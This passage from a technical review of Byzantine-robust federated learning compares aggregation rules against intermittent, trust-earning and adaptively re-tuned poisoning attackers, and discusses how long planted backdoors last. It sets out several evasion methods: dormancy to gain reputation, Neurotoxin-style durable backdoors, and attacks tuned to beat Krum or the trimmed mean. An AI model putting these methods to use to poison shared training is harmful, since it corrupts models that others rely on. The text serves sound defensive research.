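The results also depend on the attack. When the malicious clients used ALIE and the server used the geometric median, momentum with $\beta = 0.9$ performed reasonably even at $K = 5$, though the general trend was similar. DynaBRO loses its advantage when identities switch slowly enough. At $K = 100$ under sign flipping, momentum with $\beta = 0.9$ was slightly better than DynaBRO.

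In Bernoulli(p, D, δmax), each client turns malicious with probability $p$ in each iteration and stays malicious for $D$ iterations, with the malicious fraction capped at δmax. The experiment used CIFAR-10 and 25 clients, and tested the coordinate-wise median against the inner-product manipulation attack. Up to 18 of the 25 clients could be malicious at once, so some rounds had a malicious majority, a case that none of the theorems above covers.

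| $p$ | $D$ | Expected malicious share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | about 10% | momentum (0.9) slightly better than DynaBRO |
| 0.01 | 50 | 33–40% | DynaBRO much better than momentum and plain training |
| 0.05 | 10 | 33–40% | DynaBRO much better than momentum and plain training |

The shares are calculated from $p$ and $D$, ignoring the cap, and the range depends on whether a malicious client's spell can be extended. The pattern was similar with a cap of 12 of 25. This schedule changes the number of attackers as well as their identities, so it can't show how much of the damage comes from switching. Periodic(K) is a better test because it keeps the number fixed.

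Two details limit how far these results support the theory. The experiments ran without the fail-safe filter, so they do not test it. DynaBRO also uses about seven batches per update on average in this set-up, with the level capped at 7. If $K$ counts model updates, as its definition implies, DynaBRO faced roughly a seventh as many switches as its competitors at an equal computing budget.

### Later proofs for clients that come and go

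Work since DynaBRO (2024) has concentrated on partial participation, for example through client sampling, where malicious clients can be the majority in a round even though most clients overall are honest. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) makes the same point about clients with unreliable connections. Client momentum alone can't help when most of the vectors in a round are malicious.

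Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2026), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, solve this by having the server store the latest momentum of every client and apply the robust aggregator to all of them in each round, whether fresh or stored. With 25 clients and a participation rate of $p = 0.1$, the server receives 2.5 new vectors on average and takes the other 22.5 from storage. Five malicious clients therefore always supply 5 of the 25 vectors, even in a round where only they report.

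Their algorithm, DeMoA, updates the momentum of client $i$ by

$$m_i^t = (1 - \alpha p)\,m_i^{t-1} + \alpha\,g_i^t \quad\text{if the server samples client } i, \qquad m_i^t = (1 - \alpha p)\,m_i^{t-1} \quad\text{otherwise.}$$

DeMoA shrinks every client's momentum by the same factor every round. The more obvious design would shrink a client's old momentum by $1 - \alpha$ only when that client reports. That gives the same result on average, but it adds noise because the shrinkage depends on which clients happen to report.

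Unlike DynaBRO's, this proof allows clients to have different data. The error then falls to a floor proportional to $\delta\zeta^2$, where $\zeta$ measures how much the clients' gradients disagree. Such a floor is unavoidable even when all clients report every round. With the earlier methods that Otsuka and colleagues discuss, the floor rises as participation falls, but with this one it doesn't. If the disagreement fades as the model approaches its optimum, which may happen with very large models, the floor disappears.

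The theorem also limits the malicious fraction to less than $1/\big(60c(B^2 + \alpha(1-p))\big)$, where $c$ is the aggregator's quality constant and $B$ measures disagreement that grows with the gradient. Otsuka and colleagues call the limit mild. In their illustration, with $c = 10$, $B = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$, the limit is 0.19% at 10% participation. A smaller $\alpha$ relaxes it, but allowing 20% malicious clients requires $\alpha$ below about 0.009.

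Their experiments did use 20%, with 25 clients and three seeds. On CIFAR-10 at 10% participation, malicious clients were a majority of the sample at some point in the first epoch, and robust aggregation of the sampled clients alone collapsed, with or without momentum. DeMoA kept training and had the best accuracy in most settings, though it did poorly with some aggregators. The experiments have not yet included an attack aimed specifically at the stored momentum.

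DeMoA's proof assumes a fixed set of honest clients. If identities switch, the long memory that protects the server from an unlucky sample of clients would also preserve the poison of clients that have since recovered. Ordinary momentum has the same drawback to a lesser degree. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and full participation, a poisoned momentum keeps 35% of its weight after ten rounds. At 10% participation the shrinkage factor is 0.99, so it keeps 90% after ten rounds and takes about 105 rounds to fall to 35%.

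Switching identities are also an open problem in decentralized learning, where there is no central server. *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (2026) proposes a statistical test to identify malicious nodes, after which training continues without them. It leaves open whether repeating the test during training would work against nodes whose behaviour changes over time.

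## Experiments with attackers that switch on and off

The proofs for a fixed malicious set bound the worst-case harm from an intermittent attacker, but they don't establish how much harm a particular on-off schedule does. Karakulev and colleagues directly compared attackers that never paused with attackers that did, using the same attacks and datasets.

### Static and intermittent attackers side by side

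Every run had 20 clients, and each client made ten passes over its own data per round. In the two static configurations, 4 or 8 clients attacked in every round. In the dynamic configuration, up to 9 clients alternated between sending poisoned and honest updates. The datasets were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Training lasted 200 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 100 on the others.

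A Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to give each client a random mix of classes, divided the images among the clients. Its parameter was 0.5 or 1.0, and the lower value makes the mixes more uneven. (Karakulev and colleagues label 1.0 "i.i.d.", but the clients' mixes still differ considerably at that value.)

The backdoor attack on CIFAR-10 began after 200 clean rounds, because the model failed to converge if the attack ran from the start. So even the "static" backdoor attackers on this dataset changed their behaviour once.

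The study's own aggregator has a simple aim, which is to find the group of updates that lie closest together and average them. With 8 attackers among 20 clients, there are 125,970 possible groups of 12, and the server would also have to know that there are 8 attackers. The server instead gives each client $k$ a probability $\pi_k$ that its update is honest, and refines these probabilities in a loop:

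1. It computes the average of all updates and the variance of their distances from it.
2. It estimates the malicious fraction $\varepsilon$ as one minus the mean of the $\pi_k$.
3. It recalculates each client's probability as
$$\pi_k = \left(1 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{1}{p_k}\right)^{-1},$$
where $p_k$ is the height of a bell curve at the client's distance from the average. A distant update has a small $p_k$ and therefore a small $\pi_k$.
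4. It recomputes the average and the variance with the $\pi_k$ as weights, and returns to step 2 until the values settle.

Take the earlier example, in which four honest clients sent 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.4 and the attacker sent −4.0. If every probability starts at 0.9, one pass lowers the attacker's to 0.20 and leaves the honest clients near 0.6, which moves the average from 0.0 to 0.62. After another pass the attacker's probability is below 0.001 and the average is 0.98. (The published algorithm starts every probability at exactly 1. That makes $\varepsilon$ zero and would leave all clients at 1 forever, so a working program has to start a little lower.)

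The server runs this loop from scratch in every round, so the rule is memoryless, and a compromised client that behaves honestly in one round earns no extra trust in later ones. Karakulev and colleagues prove that an exact search for the tightest group would satisfy the robustness condition with $\kappa = 4\,(1 + f/(n-2f))$. With 20 clients, $\kappa$ is 5.3 for 4 attackers, 12 for 8 and 22 for 9. The proof doesn't extend to the loop, which only approximates that search.

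The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for the more uneven split (0.5). It lists test accuracy for sign flipping, where higher is better for the server, and attack success rate for the backdoor, where lower is better.

| Aggregator | Sign flip, 4 static | Sign flip, 8 static | Sign flip, up to 9 on-off | Backdoor, 4 static | Backdoor, 8 static | Backdoor, up to 9 on-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
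| Mean | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Median | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Geometric median | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Bayesian rule | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Karakulev and colleagues call the dynamic configuration highly challenging and write that most defences fail in it, but under sign flipping every robust rule ended with an accuracy of 0.88 or 0.89. The median and the trimmed mean failed against the intermittent backdoor, but they also failed against 8 static attackers. The geometric median was almost completely defeated by 8 static attackers, but it kept the intermittent ones to a success rate of 0.30. Results on Fashion-MNIST were similar, with a backdoor success rate against the geometric median of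 0.11 for 4 static attackers, 0.95 for 8 and 0.25 for up to 9 intermittent ones.

On these measures, nine clients that sometimes attacked did less harm than eight that always attacked. Multi-Krum and the Bayesian rule held off the attackers in all three configurations, so their results don't help rank them by harm.

### Why a 45% cap can be easier than a constant 40%

The 45% figure is the maximum share of active attackers in a round, and the average can be lower. If each of the nine clients tosses a fair coin every round to decide whether to attack, an average of 4.5 of the 20 updates are poisoned, or 22.5%. That is much closer to the static configuration with 4 attackers than to the one with 8. Eight or nine clients attack in only about 2% of rounds (10 of the 512 equally likely outcomes).

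But the average isn't enough to describe an attack either. The next table compares three schedules, each with a cap of nine and an average of 4.5. The last column shows Allouah and colleagues' bound for the coordinate-wise median, averaged over the rounds.

| Schedule | Rounds with 8 or 9 attackers | Average bound for the median |
|---|---|---|
| Each client tosses its own coin | 2% | 2.4 |
| The number of attackers is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9 | 20% | 5.6 |
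| All nine attack together in half of the rounds | 50% | 15.6 |

For comparison, the bound is 1.8 with 4 static attackers and 9.0 with 8. By this measure, nine clients that each decide independently at random whether to attack are therefore a mild threat, but the same nine could be a worse threat than 8 static attackers if they coordinated. The bound rises so steeply as the share of attackers nears one half that a few rounds with many attackers matter more than many rounds with few.

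Karakulev and colleagues don't state how often their nine clients attacked or whether the clients coordinated, so readers would need to get the schedule from the published code to interpret the dynamic results.

Their results for the plain mean roughly indicate how much poison arrived in total. Under label flipping on CIFAR-10, the mean's accuracy was 0.41 with 4 static attackers, 0.11 with 8, and 0.25 with the intermittent ones. If accuracy fell in a straight line between the static results, 0.25 would correspond to about six constant attackers. The same calculation gives about five for label flipping on Fashion-MNIST, and slightly more than five for random noise on either dataset. Accuracy needn't fall in a straight line, so the schedule can't be inferred from these estimates, but they all put the total amount of poison between those of the two static configurations.

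Sign flipping can't show how much more damage the harsher configurations do to mean aggregation. Four attackers who each send −4 times an honest update exactly cancel sixteen honest clients, so a model trained with mean aggregation already stops learning in the mildest configuration, and its accuracy can't fall further.

### Other differences between the configurations

The settings of two aggregators changed along with the attackers. The trimmed mean discarded 20% of the values at each end with 4 attackers, 40% with 8 and 45% in the dynamic configuration, where it was nearly a median. Multi-Krum kept 16, 12 and 11 updates in the same three configurations. For these two rules, a difference between columns may come from the setting rather than the attacker. The mean, the two medians and the Bayesian rule have no such setting, so they give a cleaner comparison. Karakulev and colleagues also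 ran a series with the trimming fixed at 40% and Multi-Krum fixed at 12 updates, but only against static attackers.

An intermittent attacker also sends honest updates when its attack is off. In a static run with 8 attackers, the model never learns from the clean data of those 8 clients. This matters if they hold an unusual share of some class. In the dynamic run, all 20 clients supply useful updates at some point.

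Under sign flipping, the medians did slightly better against the intermittent attackers than against 4 static ones, but under the backdoor they did worse. This may be because honest training undoes some of the harm from sign flipping during each pause, by moving the model back towards low error. It is less likely to remove a backdoor, since ordinary images don't contain the trigger, so the harm can survive until the next attack.

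The differences under sign flipping are small, however, and the tables give one value per setting, with no spread across repeated runs. The MNIST results show how misleading a single run can be. With intermittent backdoor attackers, the median's accuracy was 0.99 on the more uneven split and 0.10 on the more even one, which should be easier.

### EnCAgg: clients that choose each round

In *EnCAgg*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a different aggregator against intermittent attackers. Each malicious client decided independently in every round whether to poison its gradient. At most 10% of clients could attack in one set of experiments and at most 60% in the other, or 2 and 12 of the 20 clients on CIFAR-10.

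Their aggregator works as follows:

1. The server reduces each gradient to two numbers, its coordinates along the two directions in which the clients' gradients vary most.
2. It groups nearby points with DBSCAN, a clustering method that doesn't need the number of groups in advance. Distances between clients that the server knows to be honest determine how near is near enough.
3. It identifies the honest cluster from the position of these known clients, removes the other clusters and keeps isolated points for a second look.
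4. A small neural network generates artificial points around the edge of the honest cluster. The server clusters again, and honest clients with unusual data can now join through these bridging points.
5. The server discards the artificial points and averages the original gradients of the clients in the honest cluster.

Two of the attacks on CIFAR-10 were ALIE, described earlier, and Min-Max, which pushes its update as far from the honest updates as a set limit allows. FLTrust compares each update with a gradient that the server computes on its own clean data, and FLGuardian clusters the updates layer by layer. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

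| Aggregator | No attack | ALIE, cap 10% | Min-Max, cap 10% | ALIE, cap 60% | Min-Max, cap 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 82.0 | 37.1 | 43.3 | 16.8 | 15.6 |
| Krum | 73.5 | 73.3 | 71.4 | 17.2 | 17.1 |
| Median | 62.1 | 31.9 | 32.6 | 16.5 | 17.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 81.2 | 36.2 | 38.2 | 16.7 | 17.1 |
| FLTrust | 80.6 | 56.5 | 53.4 | 20.2 | 19.0 |
| FLGuardian | 81.4 | 80.4 | 80.1 | 16.6 | 16.6 |
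| EnCAgg | 81.6 | 81.0 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 80.4 |

EnCAgg lost almost no accuracy under either cap, while the other rules collapsed at 60%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the loss of an honest majority, which may be right, but the cap alone doesn't establish it. They don't state the probability of attacking. If each of the 12 clients independently had a 50% chance of attacking in each round, an average of 6 of the 20 gradients would be poisoned, and poisoned gradients would outnumber honest ones in only 0.3% of rounds, or about 16 of the 5,000 in a CIFAR-10 run. The median had also lost half of its accuracy with at most two attackers, so it could fail without a malicious majority.

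EnCAgg's advantage also depends on information that most of its competitors lack. The server needs a list of at least two clients that are certain to be honest, and the list may include up to half of the honest clients. With 8 honest clients out of 20, the list would contain two to four. The server could simply average the updates from the listed clients and ignore the rest. EnCAgg falls back on this when the clustering fails, but the comparison doesn't include it as a separate method, so it is hard to tell how much the clustering adds.

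The experiments include no static control for either cap, meaning a run in which the same number of clients attack in every round. They therefore show that EnCAgg can withstand clients that switch on and off, but not whether the switching made the attack stronger or weaker.

In a separate test, the attacker knew the aggregation rule and the honest gradients. It kept its two coordinates close to the honest cluster and hid the harmful part in the many directions that the server ignores. EnCAgg's accuracy was 97.5% at the 10% ratio and 94.7% at 60%, where plain averaging had 73.1%. The dataset isn't named, but it was presumably MNIST, because no method came near 97% on CIFAR-10 even without an attack. If so, the tailored attack lowered EnCAgg's accuracy by about four points, compared with less than one for any of the general attacks on MNIST at the 60% cap. Knowing the rule helped the attacker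 more than being able to pause. The test is weak evidence of how the other methods would do in their own worst case, since the attack targeted EnCAgg.

### Earning trust before attacking

An attacker can gain a lot by behaving honestly for a round if the server keeps trust scores, but it gains no credit if the aggregation rule ignores earlier rounds. *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (2025), which proposes a reputation system, warns that an attacker may behave well to gain trust and attack later, or that malicious clients may give each other high ratings if clients grade their peers.

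A simple model shows the size of the problem. Suppose that the server checks every update and gives it a verdict of 1 (clean) or 0 (suspicious), and that the verdict is always correct. Each client's trust moves a tenth of the way towards the latest verdict, so that

$$T_{\text{new}} = 0.9\,T_{\text{old}} + 0.1 \times \text{verdict},$$

and the server weights the client's update by its trust.

- A client that has always attacked has a trust of 0 and no influence.
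- A client that builds up full trust and then attacks in every round delivers the equivalent of about ten full-weight poisoned updates before its trust runs out.
- A client that attacks every other round keeps a trust of about 0.5. It delivers about 25 full-weight poisoned updates per 100 rounds, for as long as training lasts.

If a client attacks in a fraction $q$ of rounds, spread evenly, its trust settles near $1-q$ and its influence per round near $q(1-q)$, which is greatest at $q = 1/2$. A static attacker has $q = 1$, so its influence settles near zero, and this server's defence would look perfect in a static test.

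One fix is to ignore any update that looks suspicious in the current round, whatever the client's record. This works in the model, where verdicts are never wrong, but real verdicts are unreliable, which is why servers use the record. Alternatively, the server can lower trust faster than it restores it. If a bad verdict halves the client's trust and a good one still closes a tenth of the gap to 1, the attacks from a client that attacks every other round have a combined weight of fewer than ten full-weight updates per 100 rounds. However, a fully trusted honest client that triggers one false alarm then needs 16 clean rounds to get back to a trust of 0.9.

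*FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) scores each client on its performance, how unusual its updates look and its behaviour over time. The server includes trusted clients fully, suspicious ones partially and untrusted ones not at all. Clients with temporary faults can regain their standing, but so can an attacker who pauses. In tests with 100 clients, of which 5% to 30% were malicious, the system improved robustness by up to 16% over earlier methods. That figure is the best case across several kinds of attack, most of which don't involve earning trust.

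Younesi and colleagues also argue that filters that evaluate each round separately are vulnerable to clients that behave well for several rounds before attacking. But earlier good behaviour can't affect a filter that keeps no record, so waiting helps against such a filter only if the poison has become harder to detect in the meantime.

Che, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CHG*, give evidence that it does. They tested Multi-Krum with 20% malicious clients who relabelled one class as another, such as cats as dogs. The defence worked for about 20 rounds and then broke down, with an average attack success rate of 42% over the following 30 rounds. (They interpret this as nearly half of the poisoned updates evading detection, but the rate counts misclassified inputs, not updates.)

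Their explanation is that all updates shrink as the model converges, so honest and malicious ones start to look alike. But shrinking alone can't be the reason, because if every update became a hundred times smaller, the distances between them would shrink by the same factor and Krum would select the same clients. The poison must become small relative to the differences among honest clients, which could well happen late in training, when honest updates are mostly noise and the quirks of local data.

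An attacker could therefore have reason to wait, both because the filter is weaker later and because the server may trust the client more. Che and colleagues call this combination "adaptive strategic dormancy". Once the model converges, their defence switches to a score based partly on each client's training loss. They reason that poisoned data remain hard to fit. But each client reports its own loss, so an attacker who controls a client can report a false one.

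Defences that rely on records of past behaviour can also fail for reasons unrelated to the attack. Dao and colleagues tested FLDetector, which predicts each client's next update from its history and flags clients that deviate. In their CIFAR-10 runs it caught 20% of the poisoned updates, and 60% of the updates it flagged were honest. These figures were the same for all five attacks, which suggests that something other than the attacks determined which clients it flagged. Each client took part in only about one round in ten, so the server had little recent history from which to predict updates.

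### One burst or a long campaign

The benchmark by Dao and colleagues also shows that the best aggregator for one schedule can be among the worst for another. They trained a CIFAR-10 model for 2,300 rounds without an attack, using the chosen aggregator for the last 300. An attacker who controlled 10 of the 100 clients then planted a backdoor with a fixed pixel pattern in one of two ways. In the long campaign, compromised clients attacked whenever the server selected them over 300 rounds. In the burst, all 10 attacked in a single round and scaled up their updates to replace the global model.

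The success rates below are the 30-round averages described earlier, and the longest possible lifespan is 300 clean rounds.

| Aggregator | Long campaign: success rate | Long campaign: highest rate | Long campaign: lifespan | Burst: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 58.2% | 70.5% | 263 | 99.4% |
| Median | 59.5% | 90.9% | 6 | 49.8% |
| Geometric median | 81.0% | 95.9% | 70 | 23.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 94.6% | 20 | 0.8% |
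| Krum | 5.1% | 20.2% | 0 | 75.8% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 59.4% | 127 | 0.0% |

The trimmed mean stopped the burst almost completely and did worst in the long campaign, while Krum did the reverse. Dao and colleagues explain that the scaled updates in the burst lie far from the honest ones, so the trimmed mean discards them. But the scaled updates also lie close to one another, and Krum selects updates with near neighbours. In the long campaign, the poisoned updates are weak and resemble honest ones.

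The two cases differ in more than timing, since the burst also involves stronger updates and more attackers at once. The result also did not hold on FEMNIST, the handwriting dataset, where Krum kept the success rate below 1% in both cases.

Timing also matters to attacks that need several clients to act together. In a distributed backdoor, each attacker plants one fragment of the trigger. In the original tests of this attack, all the attackers took part at the same time, at regular intervals. Dao and colleagues found that when the server selected clients at random, the attack was much weaker than one in which every attacker plants the whole trigger. On CIFAR-10, when the server aggregated updates by their mean, the distributed attack's highest success rate was 46%, compared with 71% for the whole-trigger attack.

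### Backdoors that outlast the attackers

An aggregator may keep no memory of past rounds, but the model it updates can still carry the effects of earlier attacks. If a backdoor survives for hundreds of rounds, the attacker can stop attacking long before anyone uses it, and no filter will find anything suspicious in the meantime.

In the long campaign above, the mean had a lower peak success rate than every rule except Krum and norm clipping, but by far the longest lifespan. With the median, the success rate reached 91% but fell below 50% after six clean rounds. Median-based rules do not always shorten the lifespan, however. On FEMNIST it was 48 rounds with the mean and 156 with the geometric median. Dao and colleagues also found that a higher server learning rate lets the backdoor in faster but lets clean updates erase it faster. They recommend a value between 0.4 and 0.6 but used 0.1 for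 the defences that have a server learning rate, so differences between rows may partly reflect that choice.

Attackers can make a backdoor last by choosing which parameters to change. In Neurotoxin, a compromised client changes only parameters that honest clients rarely update, so that later training is less likely to overwrite the changes. Dao and colleagues found that Neurotoxin's success depends on whether the compromised clients share one dataset. When their data differ, the compromised clients select different parameters, some of which honest clients also use.

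*STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method to compare sparse with continuous attacks. Four agencies jointly trained a model to recognise crimes in surveillance video. One agency, which held 38% of the training videos, trained the model to classify crimes in low light as normal. The attack started in round 50 of 1,000. The server used either Federated Averaging or FedProx, a variant that keeps clients' models closer to the global model, but no robust aggregator.

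With Federated Averaging, the continuous attack reached a peak success rate of 77% and reduced ordinary accuracy by 7.5 percentage points. The sparse attack peaked at 57% and reduced accuracy by 1.7 points, which is within the normal fluctuation of 2 to 3 points between rounds. So the pauses made the attack weaker but much harder to notice from accuracy alone. The pattern was the same with FedProx.

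Kaur and colleagues also conclude that sparse attacks last longer, but the evidence for this is weaker. The next table shows how many rounds of Federated Averaging passed before the success rate settled below 25%, for each share of parameters that the attacker changed.

| Share of parameters changed | Sparse attack | Continuous attack |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250 | 53 |
| 10% | 127 | 81 |
| 15% | 58 | 70 |
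| 20% | 55 | 95 |
| 25% | 111 | 110 |
| Average | 120 | 82 |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the 5% row. Without it, the averages are 88 and 89 rounds. With FedProx, the continuous attack lasted 136 rounds on average, against 119. A model without a backdoor would also miss some crimes in the dark, so a rate near 25% may not be due to the attack. The comparison doesn't include the number of rounds the sparse attacker used, so the damage per poisoned update can't be calculated.

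Other studies remove the attackers partway through training to see whether the attack's effects last. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) removed them after 400 rounds on CIFAR-10, using FLAME, a filter that clusters updates and discards outliers, as the defence. A backdoor whose trigger the attacker had kept optimising remained effective, while Neurotoxin and a simple fixed trigger gradually faded. FLAME isn't a demanding test, though, since it caught only about 12% of the poisoned updates from the fixed-pattern attack on CIFAR-10 in the benchmark by Dao and colleagues.

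In *Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2023), several attacks reached success rates of nearly 100% against plain averaging during the first 100 rounds. By round 300, the rate was still 80% for an attack that had trained on simulations of later rounds but below 40% for all the others, a difference that results taken at round 100 would not have shown.

Lifespans depend heavily on the threshold. *SDBA* (2024) uses three thresholds for its text model, counting a backdoor as active above 50%, faded at 30% and gone at 3%. A high threshold can also give misleading lifespans. IBA, the attack with a trained trigger generator, lasted 299 rounds on CIFAR-10 under nearly every aggregator in the benchmark, including Krum. But Dao and colleagues noticed that its triggers fooled the model up to 60% of the time before any client had sent a poisoned update. A clean model could therefore count as having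 a backdoor at a 50% threshold, and part of IBA's lifespan may reflect how well its triggers fool any model of this kind.

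## Experiments with attacks re-tuned each round to the server's rule

A re-tuned attack usually runs in every round, unlike an intermittent one. Most published versions adjust to each round's updates and assume that the attacker knows which aggregator the server uses. An experiment that compares such an attack with a fixed one therefore changes both whether the attack adapts and what the attacker knows.

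### The search for the best strength

In each round, the attacker takes three steps:

1. It observes the honest updates $x_1^t, \dots, x_h^t$, or estimates them from the clients it controls, and computes their mean $\bar{x}_H^t$.
2. It picks a harmful direction $p^t$. A common choice is the negative sign of the honest mean, which pushes every parameter by the same amount against honest training.
3. It tries a range of strengths $\gamma$, runs the aggregator $F$ on each, and keeps the strength that moves the output furthest from the honest mean.

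With $m$ malicious clients that all send the same vector, the third step solves

$$\gamma^t = \arg\max_{\gamma}\; \left\| F\big(x_1^t, \dots, x_h^t,\; \underbrace{\bar{x}_H^t + \gamma p^t, \dots, \bar{x}_H^t + \gamma p^t}_{m \text{ copies}}\big) - \bar{x}_H^t \right\| .$$

In the earlier example, four honest clients send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.4, with a mean of 1.0. The attacker controls a fifth client and sends $1.0 - \gamma$ to push the aggregate down. The server sets $f = 1$.

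| Strength $\gamma$ | Value sent | Trimmed mean: output (error) | Krum: output (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.93 (0.07) | 0.90 (0.10) |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.88 (0.12) | 0.75 (0.25) |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.87 (0.13) | 0.70 (0.30) |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.87 (0.13) | 0.90 (0.10) |
| 5 | −4.00 | 0.87 (0.13) | 0.90 (0.10) |

Against the trimmed mean, the error grows with the attack strength $\gamma$ until the attacker's value passes the lowest honest one at $\gamma = 0.3$, and then stays the same. The attacker doesn't need to search for a precise strength, because any strength above 0.3 does the maximum damage. Against Krum, a strength between 0.3 and 0.4 makes the rule pick the lowest honest value, but anything stronger leaves the attacker too isolated to influence the choice.

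Later in training, the honest updates might shrink to 30% of their size. An attacker who kept $\gamma = 0.35$ would overshoot, and Krum's error would be 0.03. Re-tuning to $\gamma = 0.105$ would raise the error to 0.09. But an attacker could get the same result without a search by always using 1.37 times the honest standard deviation, which shrinks along with the updates. ALIE, which keeps malicious updates within the honest clients' spread, already works this way. A search helps only when the shape of the honest distribution changes, not just its scale.

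### STAT-OPT and DYN-OPT

Two optimisation attacks have become standard tests, one published by Fang and colleagues in 2020 and the other by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr in 2021. Lee and colleagues call them STAT-OPT and DYN-OPT, for static and dynamic optimisation. STAT-OPT searches for a strength that gets the poisoned updates past the aggregator, though it may not find the best one. DYN-OPT searches for the largest strength that works against the specific aggregator. Both start from the current honest updates, so both count as re-tuned attacks here, even though the first is called "static".

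Lee and colleagues ran both attacks against the same seven aggregators, with 20% of the clients in each round malicious. They tuned one version of each attack to Krum and another to the trimmed mean. The attackers could see the honest updates. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for the runs where the attack matched the server's rule, counting Multi-Krum as a match for Krum. In the "uneven" version of MNIST, clients hold different mixes of digits.

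| Server's rule | Dataset | No attack | STAT-OPT | DYN-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | MNIST, even | 97.0 | 96.2 | 90.3 |
| Trimmed mean | MNIST, uneven | 96.0 | 95.2 | 90.0 |
| Trimmed mean | CIFAR-10 | 71.9 | 46.5 | 52.1 |
| Trimmed mean | FEMNIST | 80.6 | 76.1 | 63.7 |
| Multi-Krum | MNIST, even | 96.4 | 84.3 | 84.1 |
| Multi-Krum | MNIST, uneven | 96.2 | 56.4 | 52.7 |
| Multi-Krum | CIFAR-10 | 71.4 | 31.8 | 41.9 |
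| Multi-Krum | FEMNIST | 83.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 |

Lee and colleagues describe DYN-OPT as the stronger attack. It did more harm in six of the eight cases, though the difference was tiny in two of them. On CIFAR-10, STAT-OPT did more harm to both rules, by 6 and 10 points. The ranking was the same in all eight cases when the attackers had to estimate the honest updates from their own clients, so the reversal on CIFAR-10 is probably not due to chance in a single run.

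A better search for attack strength can do less harm because it doesn't directly optimise for a drop in accuracy. The strongest attack that gets past the server's rule in one round may not move the aggregate the furthest, and the attack that moves it the furthest in one round may not do the most damage over the 2,000 rounds of a CIFAR-10 run.

### Optimised attacks in ByzFL

González and colleagues apply this search to inner-product manipulation and ALIE in ByzFL, their testing library. The user sets the attack strength once in the standard versions, while the optimised versions, Opt-IPM and Opt-ALIE, search a preset grid for the strength to use in each round.

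The search can't make up for a poor direction. In an example with 10 honest clients, 2 malicious ones and very different data on each client, the trimmed mean, applied after two steps that make the updates more alike, did well against Opt-ALIE but poorly against two other attacks. González and colleagues don't report how much more harm the optimised versions do than the fixed ones.

Such a comparison would still not show whether any difference came from fitting the attack's strength to the current round or from knowing the server's rule. The optimised attacker has both advantages, because its search runs the server's own aggregator, while the fixed attacker has neither.

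### Knowing the rule and adjusting to the round

Lee and colleagues' experiments help to separate the two causes because they also include attacks tuned to the wrong rule and attacks that ignore the rule. Min-Max, which ignores the rule, uses the largest strength in each round that keeps the poisoned update no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. The next table compares Min-Max with ALIE and DYN-OPT. All three attackers saw the honest updates and pushed in the same direction.

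| Server's rule | Dataset | ALIE | Min-Max | DYN-OPT, right rule | DYN-OPT, wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | MNIST, even | 97.0 | 87.1 | 90.3 | 87.6 |
| Trimmed mean | MNIST, uneven | 96.9 | 87.4 | 90.0 | 88.0 |
| Trimmed mean | CIFAR-10 | 71.6 | 60.7 | 52.1 | 63.8 |
| Trimmed mean | FEMNIST | 84.0 | 57.6 | 63.7 | 62.5 |
| Multi-Krum | MNIST, even | 96.5 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 96.5 |
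| Multi-Krum | MNIST, uneven | 96.3 | 54.2 | 52.7 | 96.3 |
| Multi-Krum | CIFAR-10 | 71.6 | 44.2 | 41.9 | 71.5 |
| Multi-Krum | FEMNIST | 72.3 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 83.7 |

DYN-OPT did no damage to Multi-Krum when tuned to the trimmed mean, but a great deal when tuned to Krum. On three of the four datasets, the trimmed mean did slightly worse against the attack tuned to Krum than against the one tuned to the trimmed mean. The one-dimensional example has the same pattern. The strength that beats Krum also beats the trimmed mean. A very large strength works just as well against the trimmed mean but fails against Krum.

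In these tests, knowing the server's rule usually gave an attacker little or no advantage over the best attack that doesn't need it. Min-Max, which doesn't need the rule, came within about two points of DYN-OPT against Multi-Krum on every dataset. Against the trimmed mean, it did more harm than DYN-OPT on every dataset except CIFAR-10. The 30-point difference in accuracy against Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10 overstates the benefit of knowing the rule, because an attacker who doesn't know it could use Min-Max instead of guessing.

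An informed attacker has a clear advantage against some rules. DnC, for example, drops the updates that lie furthest out along the direction in which all updates vary most. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy was 72% without an attack and 47% against an attack tuned to it. The accuracy stayed at 72% when the tuned attacker couldn't see the honest updates, so here the attacker needed to know both the rule and the honest updates.

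This experiment does not isolate the benefit of re-tuning the attack each round, because it did not include the best fixed multiple. ALIE and Min-Max differ only in how they set the attack's strength, and ALIE did almost no harm in seven of the eight cases. However, ALIE's fixed multiple may have been too small throughout, in which case a larger one might have matched Min-Max.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, tested a backdoor attack that starts from a poisoned update and moves it towards the honest ones until it is close enough to pass the server's filter. They tried every combination of whether the attacker knew the server's rule and whether it could see the honest updates. An attacker that couldn't see the honest updates used clean updates from its own clients instead.

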